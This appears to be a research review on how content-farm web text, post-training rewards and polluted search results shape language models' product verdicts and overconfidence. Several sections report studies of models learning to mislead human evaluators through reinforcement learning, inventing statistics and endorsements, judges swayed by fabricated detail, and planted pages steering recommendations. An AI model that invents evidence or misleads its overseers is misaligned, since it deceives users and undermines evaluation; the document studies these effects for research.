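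A reviewer that criticises everything will find every planted error, so detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms. In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments without extended reasoning and found 66 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and found 52. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues used the clean copies in their own study to measure false alarms. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%, but across the leading systems combined, 30% of the complaints about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% of those in machine-learning papers were false. Stock criticism can be as uninformative as stock praise, but a test that contains only flawed items would reward it.

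Neither study gave the same papers to human referees. Since experts are known to miss major errors, a score of 71 out of 100 may be better or worse than a typical referee's.

### Formatting, tone and invented detail

Many developers use language models as judges, to pick the better of two answers or to grade other models. Like quality filters, these judges can respond to presentation as well as content.

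*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five such models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and other formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, which suggests that formatting makes an answer only slightly easier to read, if at all. The order of the two answers hardly affected the models' choices, unlike in *Tampered ML*. One possible reason is that the research plans in *Tampered ML* were much harder to tell apart, so order could influence the choice more.

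A confident tone can also sway a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists among the known biases a preference for assertive answers over hedged ones and for answers that contain numbers and technical terms. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives examples of test answers for this bias. One calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. Another cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. An invented trial with two cats and 91 grams of sand would appeal to the same preferences.

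*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models. Models' explanations can also disguise the bias. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which model judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the answers' surface form.

A fifth version of the vacuum cleaner notes could test for these biases. In it, the motor still burns out, but the text is confident, neatly formatted and full of figures unrelated to the motor. If the verdict improves, the model is responding to style. A judge model used to grade the test may have the same biases, so a team that has one decide whether a stated reason is specific should remove the formatting first. People should also check a sample of its decisions, including some where the reason sounds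 precise but mentions the wrong fact.

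## What training on such text does to a model's judgments

Pretraining on web text could lead a model to give weak and overconfident verdicts. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a stretch of text. A program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that came next. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. If a page calls the Halden V6 one of the best cordless vacuums on the market, the penalty falls as the model learns to predict those words, even if the vacuum's motor burns out within a month.

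The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose a fraction r of the reviews of similar products end in praise, and the model gives praise a probability of q. Its average penalty for the verdict is

−r × log q − (1 − r) × log(1 − q)

The derivative is zero when r / q = (1 − r) / (1 − q), that is, when q = r. Adding positive reviews to the corpus therefore raises the model's probability of praise, whatever the products are like.

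A model can become better at predicting its training text without improving its judgments. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on Wikipedia text that favours animal welfare. The model's perplexity on such text fell from 11.9 to 8.4, while a model fine-tuned on other text had a perplexity of 12.4. The drop means that the model became better at predicting what advocates write, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model's own answers about animals changed.

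### A corpus with two kinds of reviewer

Suppose content farms write 60% of the reviews in a corpus and praise 95% of products regardless of quality. Honest reviewers write the other 40%. They praise 85% of good products and, by mistake, 20% of bad ones.

| Writers | Share of reviews | Good products praised | Bad products praised | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content farms | 60% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
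| Honest reviewers | 40% | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 91% | 65% | 26 points |

A model that can't tell the two groups apart learns the bottom row:

good products: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91%

bad products: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%

Because the farms' reviews have no discrimination, the result is the share of honest reviews times their discrimination, or 0.4 × 65 = 26 points. It would be 52 points if farms wrote 20% of the reviews, and 13 if they wrote 80%.

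Pretraining would penalise this model for agreeing with the honest reviewers. When a product is bad, predicting praise with 65% probability gives an average penalty of 0.65 (using natural logarithms), while predicting it with the honest reviewers' probability of 20% gives 1.12. More training on the same corpus would therefore push a model with better judgment back toward the mixture.

The damage can be worse when a chatbot has to give a verdict. If it always gave the more probable one, it would praise every product, because 91% and 65% are both above half, and its discrimination would be zero. Under the same rule, a model trained on the honest reviews alone would get every product right. But the information is still there after training on the farm reviews. In this idealised corpus, a chatbot that recommended a product only when its probability of praise was above 78% would also be right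 every time. Later training could in principle teach a model that stricter standard.

Farms distort praise much more than criticism. If half the products are good, 78 of every 100 reviews are positive, and farms write 57 of those, or 73%. They write only 3 of the 22 negative ones. Positive verdicts in the mixture are right 58% of the time, compared with 81% for honest reviewers, while negative verdicts are right 80% of the time, compared with 84%. If farm reviews weaken a model's judgment, its recommendations should suffer more than its warnings. The model would also learn most of its wording for praise from farms, including the tone of certainty.

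All the percentages are invented, though a 60% share of reviews is compatible with a small share of the corpus. It would arise if 3% of pages were pseudo-analysis and 2% were honest reviews. The example also assumes that

- farms cover good and bad products equally, although they may prefer products that sell well or pay a high commission;
- every review counts the same, although long ones contribute more words to training;
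- the model has enough other information about a product, such as its description, to distinguish good ones from bad ones;
- no forum posts, recall notices or laboratory reports correct the picture.

A further assumption is that the model learns the verdict and not just the product's name. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, though it tested reviews in the prompt, not in the training data. Five models chose between products whose specifications made one choice clearly correct. Switching the reviews from the best product to an inferior one shifted the probability of a choice by 16.89 percentage points, while switching them from criticism to praise shifted it by only 2.19. If pretraining works similarly, a content farm that publishes hundreds of pages about a product could promote it even without praising it.

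### How a source cue separates the reviewers

A model can separate the two groups again if something in the text shows who wrote it. Given a farm's web address, it can predict praise 95% of the time, and given an honest reviewer's address, it can predict praise for 85% of good products and 20% of bad ones. Using this cue lowers the training penalty, so pretraining reinforces it even though nobody has labelled the sources.

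Most cues only partly separate honest reviews from farm reviews. Suppose details of a test, such as grams of sand, appear in 80% of honest reviews and 20% of farm reviews. The honest share of reviews with such details is then 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 73%, so a model's discrimination after seeing them would be 0.73 × 65, or 47 points. Without the details, the honest share is 14% and the discrimination is 9 points. As farms learn to invent tests, both discrimination figures move back toward 26.

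A user who asks a chatbot for a good vacuum cleaner supplies no web address or test results. Because the question resembles the title of a buying guide, the model may answer like a content farm even if it has learned both kinds of review perfectly. A source cue therefore helps only if the prompt or post-training steers the model toward writing like the honest reviewers.

### Evidence that models learn which sources are reliable

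In an early experiment, reported in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a marker on good sources helps a model remember facts. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. One eighth of the text was useful, and each useful fact appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the models to learn much about them. This junk cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful text alone.

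The researchers then put a special marker at the start of every useful text, as one might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. This reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although the models were given no explanation of the marker. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, adding the marker restored capacity to its level without junk.

Highly repetitive junk did no harm in these experiments. When the seven eighths repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the models remembered the useful facts as well as before. This doesn't show that repetitive templated pages are harmless, because the repeated biographies didn't contradict the useful ones, whereas a farm and an honest reviewer can disagree about the same vacuum cleaner. In the mixture example, the discrimination would still fall to 26 points even if the farms all published the same sentence.

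A model may also use what it has learned about a source when it meets new statements from that source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in two stages. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text:

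- definitions stating which person an alias stood for, each beginning with one of two random tags;
- questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living.

In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers about them. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag.

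The difference was small but statistically clear. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and it grew with model size and with the reliability of the tag. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. A review site that has tested products honestly for years and then starts selling its verdicts might benefit from the same effect.

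When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. The researchers used only toy data, and they say that repeating the work with real training data is an important next step.

Real honest reviewers don't share a tag, so a model would have to recognise them by their writing. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that models group sources with shared features, such as a formal style, and can then extend a group's truthfulness to new subjects. They fine-tuned the model Alpaca on true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, then tested it on 164 unrelated questions. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before the training and 74% after. Training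 on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Facts about blood types can't help a model answer a question about climate, so it must have learned something more general.

The effect may be fairly shallow. The researchers note that "no" is often the right answer to these questions. On a different collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while false training lowered it to 31%.

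They also trained small models on equations from several invented sources. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, and the sources differed in which they tended to use. In one version, some sources were truthful about nearly every operator, and the model predicted that a truthful source would also be right about an operator it had never seen that source use. In another version, each source was truthful about different operators, and the model no longer generalised in this way. The result suggests that a model could learn to recognise honest reviewers if they resembled one another and were honest about most things. It may fail when a magazine tests cameras carefully but copies its mattress reviews from press releases.

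The small models also computed both the true and the false answer before giving either. Simple classifiers could recover each from the model's internal state with roughly 80% to 100% accuracy. Training that favours one kind of source may therefore change which answer a model gives without erasing the other.

More recent work shows a drawback of relying on sources. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes training three models to choose the better of two products. The training rewarded them only for choosing the product that better met the buyer's requirements, but in 80% of the pairs that product carried the same source's label. The models came to prefer that source even when both products met the requirements equally well. Models can thus rely on a source cue instead of examining the product.

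### Learning the style without the checking

A model that can't separate the sources will still learn how reviews sound. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) traced sentence patterns from a model's output back to its training data. They replaced every word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they call syntactic templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same template but almost no words in common.

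When several models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of their summaries contained at least one common six-word template. The figure for human writing, averaged over the reviews themselves and human summaries of them, was 38%. The researchers then searched the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. About 75% of OLMo's templates were among the most common sequences in a ten-billion-token sample, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The first saved version of the model, trained on only four billion tokens, already tended to produce these patterns.

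A pattern that a model uses often is likely to be ordinary English, so some of this overlap is unavoidable. In summaries of medical evidence, which have a fixed format, 83% of human texts contained templates, almost as high a share as the 88% for models. The study shows that a model's sentence patterns come largely from pretraining, but it doesn't trace where the model's verdicts come from. A later paper, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), found that models also form misleading links between sentence templates and subject areas. Models could plausibly form a similar link between the sentence patterns of buying guides and praise, but these experiments did not test for one.

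Another older experiment shows how far style and accuracy can diverge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. GPT-4 rated 57% of the answers from one model, LLaMA, as authoritative in tone before the training and 98% to 99% afterwards, the same as for ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

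Training on text that taught the models to sound like an expert lowered their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The seven-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15. Training them instead on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers raised the scores to 22 and 27.

Pseudo-analysis could have the same effect on judgments, but the experiment did not test this directly. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained base models on relatively little text, whereas pretraining uses far more text of many kinds. They also tested the models on facts rather than evaluations. And ChatGPT's answers were mostly sound, unlike a content farm's articles, so the problem was the gap between ChatGPT's knowledge and that of the models trained on its answers.

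In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied which training texts influence the confidence that models state in their answers. They had open models answer factual questions and then state the probability that each answer was right. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability. They estimated each text's influence on the stated confidence by comparing the change that training on the text would make to the model with the change that would make its confidence statement more likely.

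In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, texts about the subject had more influence than generic texts about confidence in about 44% of comparisons, a ratio of 0.78 to 1. The researchers conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. But in the seven-billion-parameter version, the ratio was 1.42 to 1 in favour of texts about the subject. The method only estimates influence. Testing it properly would require retraining a model without the texts, and the researchers note that such estimates sometimes predict the results of retraining poorly.

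### Whether junk text weakens reasoning

Untested reviews go straight to a verdict, so a model trained on many of them might learn to skip the steps that should come before one. In the nearest experiment, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four models on Twitter posts and then repeated their instruction tuning, which is post-training on examples of requests and good answers. They defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, very popular posts, which they compared with long posts that had no likes, replies or reposts. For the second, a language model sorted posts by content and labelled clickbait, exaggeration and conspiracy theories as junk.

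The researchers tested how different amounts of junk affected Llama 3 8B's performance on hard school science questions that it had to answer step by step.

| Junk share of the posts | Correct answers, short popular posts as junk | Correct answers, sensational posts as junk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

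The model's score fell by 15 percentage points when all the posts it trained on were short and popular. In most of its wrong answers, the model gave no reasoning, and training on the junk posts made this more common. That resembles the suspected effect of pseudo-analysis.

The second column is more relevant to reviews because it sorts posts by what they say. In that column, junk did no visible harm until it exceeded 80% of the posts. Pseudo-analysis probably makes up a few percent of a crawl, and even a corpus in which it dominates the reviews contains plenty of other text that shows reasoning. On this evidence, realistic amounts of pseudo-analysis seem unlikely to cause a general loss of reasoning. Much less is needed to shift a model's verdicts, because that depends on the farms' share of the reviews, not of the whole corpus.

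The comparison is also imperfect because posts of fewer than 30 tokens rarely have room for an argument, while the vacuum article runs to 1,000 words. But shortness doesn't fully explain the gap between junk and comparison posts, which was 16.6 points when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone and 10 points when they selected by length alone. They also did not test whether the models' evaluations became less accurate.

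### Brand preferences before and after post-training

People mostly use models that have been through post-training, so an effect in the base model matters only if some of it remains afterwards. To study this, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models from scratch on web text with a small addition, well under 1%, that deliberately promoted one company over a competitor. They then compared the probability the models gave to new statements favouring the promoted company with the probability they gave to the same statements with the names swapped.

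The largest base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of cases at the highest dose, compared with 52.5% for a model without the added text. After instruction tuning, which didn't include any of the promotional text, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so the effect shrank from 19 points to less than 3. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in the two largest.

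The trend with size is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. The experiment also doesn't establish whether instruction tuning removed the preference or only made it less visible in chat format. And a preference for one company is much narrower than a habit of praising everything. Instruction tuning might remove the preference but not the habit, or might even strengthen the habit by rewarding a helpful, positive tone.

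Broader changes seem to last longer. Xing and colleagues tried to repair the model they had trained on short popular posts, using 50,000 instruction examples with almost five times as many tokens as the posts. The model still scored 17.3 percentage points lower than the original model on the science questions. However, they had trained it on the posts after its original post-training, which is the reverse of the usual order. In the 2024 study of templates, Shaib and colleagues found that fine-tuning and training on human preferences did not overwrite the sentence patterns from pretraining.

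*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), the study closest to product reviews, followed brand recommendations through every stage of training. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The models most often named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but most often chose Brooks when asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. The named brands were market leaders, while the picks were mostly brands with a specialist following.

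Part of this difference was already present after pretraining. The base version of the open model Tulu 3 completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The model had evidently learned from its corpus that people favour different brands when giving advice than when merely mentioning them.

Parikh then examined three open models whose developers had released a version after each training stage. Training on example answers mostly left the models' picks unchanged. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. This stage moved the picks 11 to 24 percentage points toward the brands that the 102 models usually pick. Yet the preference data hardly mentioned these brands. In 260,000 pairs for one of the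 models, the better answer to a request for advice named the favoured brand only three times. Preference training can evidently change a model's judgments about things that its examples hardly mention.

Parikh did not trace the associations to particular web pages, so the results don't show that affiliate pages are responsible. Runners' forums could have produced the preference for Brooks just as easily. The study also did not compare the brands with test results, so it did not measure discrimination, and Brooks may well be the better recommendation. The three open models came from one laboratory and had similar training. In one of them, the change appeared at a later stage when Parikh sampled answers instead of measuring probabilities.

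The models did not check anything before recommending. In a small trial, Claude Opus 5.5 had access to web search but answered all 42 questions without using it. Its picks depended on what it had learned about brands in training, so they would not change if Brooks altered its shoes next month.

Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judged which answers were better. For Tulu 3, that judge was GPT-4o, and where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from Tulu's base model, preference training moved Tulu toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points. The estimate is uncertain (90% interval: 2 to 14 points), and Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data. If the explanation is right, removing pseudo-analysis from a model's own corpus would not be enough to remove its influence, because a judge that learned from similar pages could pass on the same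 preferences.

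## Telling web data apart from other causes

A chatbot that confidently praises a bad vacuum cleaner may have learned to do so from content farms in its pretraining data, but two other explanations are at least as plausible. Post-training may have rewarded it for sounding sure, or it may have repeated an empty review it found through a web search. The remedy depends on the cause, since cleaning the pretraining corpus won't change what post-training rewards or which pages a search returns.

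### Calibration before and after post-training

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave early evidence that this can damage calibration. The GPT-4 charts, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cover multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 assigned to an answer closely matched how often that answer was right, but the match was worse afterwards.

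Developers rarely publish this comparison now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

The broadest evidence therefore comes from open models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers were Paris, the confidence was 70%.

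Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. The post-trained versions were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The researchers also followed Mistral 7B through its post-training. Training on example answers did little harm to its calibration, but direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, left it clearly miscalibrated. All the versions had the same pretraining, so web data alone can't explain the change.

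Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the likelier one is right 60% of the time. The pretraining penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 60%. Now suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the likelier answer 60% of the time, its average reward is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A model that always gives the likelier answer earns a reward of 0.60. The reward therefore favours giving the same answer every time, which looks like 100% confidence when someone asks the question repeatedly.

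*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model also became more accurate, but it was too confident even in its wrong answers.

The way a tester asks questions also affects the comparison. In Nakkiran and colleagues' study, base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than the base version. A fair comparison needs the same answer format for both versions and several wordings of each question.

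None of these questions required an evaluation, so good calibration on them does not rule out the web data as a cause. Pretraining fits a model's confidence to how often people write something. Most pages that name the capital of France are right, but most reviews of a vacuum cleaner may not be. In the earlier example of a corpus with two kinds of reviewer, the model's most likely verdict was praise for every product, with an average confidence of 78%. If half the products were bad, that verdict would be right only half the time. A base model could predict reviews perfectly and still be overconfident about products by 28 percentage points.

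### Raters and reward models

People who rate chatbot answers seem to dislike hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. The base models hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") more often than they expressed certainty ("I'm certain it's"), while models trained on human feedback generally did the reverse.

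To find out why, the researchers examined a public reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings ("It's") scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The preference data used to train the reward model had a much weaker bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters disliked hedging without favouring expressions of certainty.

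Readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In one experiment, 25 participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers that expressed certainty. A buyer would probably read "The Halden V6 cleans any surface" as confident too, although the sentence doesn't say how sure the writer is.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias when models stated their confidence as a score. The reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Correcting either the reward model's training or the reward itself reduced calibration error while performance stayed about the same. This is stronger evidence of the reward's role than a before-and-after comparison, because changing only the reward reduced the overconfidence.

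Reinforcement learning can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had one model answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and had another write programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of the same task and one on general chatbot preferences.

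| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, that share rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often. So a flawed reward can produce convincing but unsupported answers without any change to the pretraining data.

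The reading model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but its later inventions were more convincing. In one answer it made up economic statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened an existing habit. That habit could have come from web pages or from the example arguments the researchers used to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. Web data and post-training may both contribute to the same bad answer, if web data supplies the invented test with two cats and post-training makes the model use it more often.

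### Grading that punishes "I don't know"

Developers choose models partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model whose best guess has a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns

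p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if *p* is above 75%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the same researchers, applied the idea to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models were given 4,326 factual questions and the scoring rule. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. The article also compares two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Although o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, it had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

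This argument identifies a motive for developers to prefer models that guess, but the researchers did not train models under different grading rules to see how much the rules matter. They also trace some errors to pretraining. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the corpus is correct. A model might similarly invent a verdict on a vacuum cleaner that only one person reviewed, even if developers removed every content farm from its training data.

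Models also copy errors from their training data. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of these copied errors, such as common misconceptions. Post-training could therefore correct some of what a model learned from bad reviews while making the model sound more confident about the rest.

### When the model has just read an empty page

Chatbots with web search can pick up a verdict from the pages they find while answering. Luo and Chen (2026) tested this in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* with 12 models and 225 products, from phones to restaurants. They used saved search results in which some pages recommended brands that don't exist.

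| Search results that the model read | Answers recommending an invented brand |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| Original pages only | 0% |
| One altered page, in first place | 2% to 27%, depending on the model |
| Altered pages in the first three places | 13% to 74%, depending on the model |

The models couldn't have learned about these brands in pretraining, so the search results must have caused nearly all of these recommendations. When a single altered page appeared lower in the results, only 1% to 4% of answers recommended its brand.

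Models were more vulnerable when they lacked firm knowledge of the real brands. With three altered pages, they recommended invented restaurants in 82% of cases but invented phones and computers in 23%. They tended to recommend invented brands less often in categories where different models named the same real brands without searching (a correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories). Removing most product pages from a training corpus might therefore make a model depend more on search results.

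The search results also don't explain everything the models wrote. When recommending an invented screen protector, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro added praise that was on none of the altered pages, including a claim that technical forums often recommended it. Across the study, answers that promoted an invented brand contained 1.5 to 11 times as many such phrases as answers that didn't. The models must have learned in training to invent endorsements, though the experiment doesn't show at which stage.

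In two models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the share of bad recommendations by 18 and 9 percentage points. Telling the models to be wary of unfamiliar brands raised the share by an average of 10.5 points across all 12 models. In the six open models, the share fell from 50.4% to 42.1% when pages from news media and brands' own sites came first and pages that anyone can write came last. The study used invented brands, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary affiliate pages lead a model to recommend a real product that is bad.

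Pages that add no new information can fill search results without making factual answers less accurate. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions with ten web pages each and gradually added machine-written articles that summarised those pages. When the articles made up 67% of the available pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, but answer accuracy stayed between about 68% and 71%. The articles drew on the original pages and contained the right answer more often than those pages did, so the steady accuracy isn't surprising. A summary of ten vacuum reviews would likewise preserve the wattage, but if none of the reviewers had tested the vacuum, the summary would sound more confident without adding any evidence.

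Some confident recommendations involve no search at all, like the brands that Claude Opus 5.5 recommended in Parikh's trial.

### What to expect from each cause

The three explanations lead to different expectations about when the problem appears.

| Main cause | Base model | Same model after post-training | Finished model with search switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web data | Verdicts differ too little between good and bad products | Much the same, unless post-training corrects it | No better |
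| Post-training | Verdicts follow the evidence, with suitable confidence | Confidence rises more than accuracy | No better |
| Live search | Verdicts follow the evidence | Still sound when the model doesn't search | The problem disappears |

If post-training adds ten percentage points of confidence to every verdict, the model will sound too sure but still prefer the same products. The studies of post-training provide plenty of evidence about overconfidence but almost none about whether a model can tell good products from bad ones. Web data therefore remains a plausible cause of poor discrimination between products, even if post-training causes most of the overconfidence.

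Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so a tester should show them a few worked examples and then let them complete a line such as "Recommended:" with yes or no. The post-trained model should get the same prompt. The tester can calculate both models' confidence from the probability of each answer, and separately ask the post-trained model to state its confidence as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated percentages are not, and vice versa.

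Switching search off can also mislead, because it removes real test reports along with empty reviews. It is better to compare the model's answers when it is given a fixed set of empty reviews, a fixed set of real tests of the same products, and no pages.

If content farms cause the model's overconfidence, its judgments should be worst in product categories where farms write most of the reviews, and its praise should be less reliable than its criticism. If post-training is the cause, the model should also be overconfident about trivia and in its negative verdicts. But rewarding friendliness during post-training could also inflate praise, so comparing categories is more informative than comparing praise with criticism.

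### The deciding experiment

None of these comparisons changes the web data itself. An experiment that did would use three pretraining corpora of equal size:

- one that keeps its pseudo-analysis;
- one without it, filled up to the same length with a random selection of the remaining text;
- one in which a tested review of the same length and topic replaces each page of pseudo-analysis.

All the models would then go through identical post-training, with the same examples and reward model. The team would run the swap test before and after post-training, and test the finished models with each fixed set of search results.

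Comparing the first two corpora shows what a developer would gain by filtering the pages out. But the filtered corpus has less text about products, so a model trained on it might do worse because it knows less about vacuum cleaners. The third corpus solves this by keeping the length and topic the same. If the model trained on it judges better than the other two models, and those two judge equally poorly, the main problem is a lack of honest reviews, which filtering alone would not fix.

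If the models differ before post-training but not afterwards, the web data has an effect that post-training removes or hides. If all the base models are well calibrated and all the post-trained models are equally overconfident, post-training is the cause. To compare the effects of web data and post-training directly, the team could post-train each base model a second time with a reward corrected for its bias toward confidence, as in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. Post-training usually costs far less than pretraining, so this would add little to the total cost.

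The main practical difficulty is finding enough tested reviews. If pseudo-analysis makes up 3% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, replacing it would take more than two million reviews of 1,000 words. A team with 50,000 tested reviews could instead keep only 50,000 matching pages of pseudo-analysis in the first corpus and remove all other pseudo-analysis from the three corpora. Those pages would make up less than 0.1% of the text, so the effect might be too small to detect.

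A language model could also write the reviews from a laboratory's measurements. The same model should write the empty reviews from specification sheets, or the two sets will differ in style as well as evidence. Either way, the reviews should not cover the products in the test. Otherwise, a model could score well by remembering their verdicts.

### Test items, training runs and model size

Suppose models trained on one corpus give the right verdict on 65% of products and models trained on another on 70%. If half the products are good, this is a rise in discrimination from 0.30 to 0.40. The number of test products needed for each corpus is

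n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A team that compares all three corpora should use a stricter false-alarm limit for each comparison, which raises the number needed to about 1,830.

The formula assumes that each model judges different products. If all the models judge the same products, the team needs fewer, because only the products two models disagree on affect the comparison. If two models disagree on a quarter of the products, about 780 are enough. The team doesn't know the rate of disagreement in advance, so 1,370 is a sensible number to plan for.

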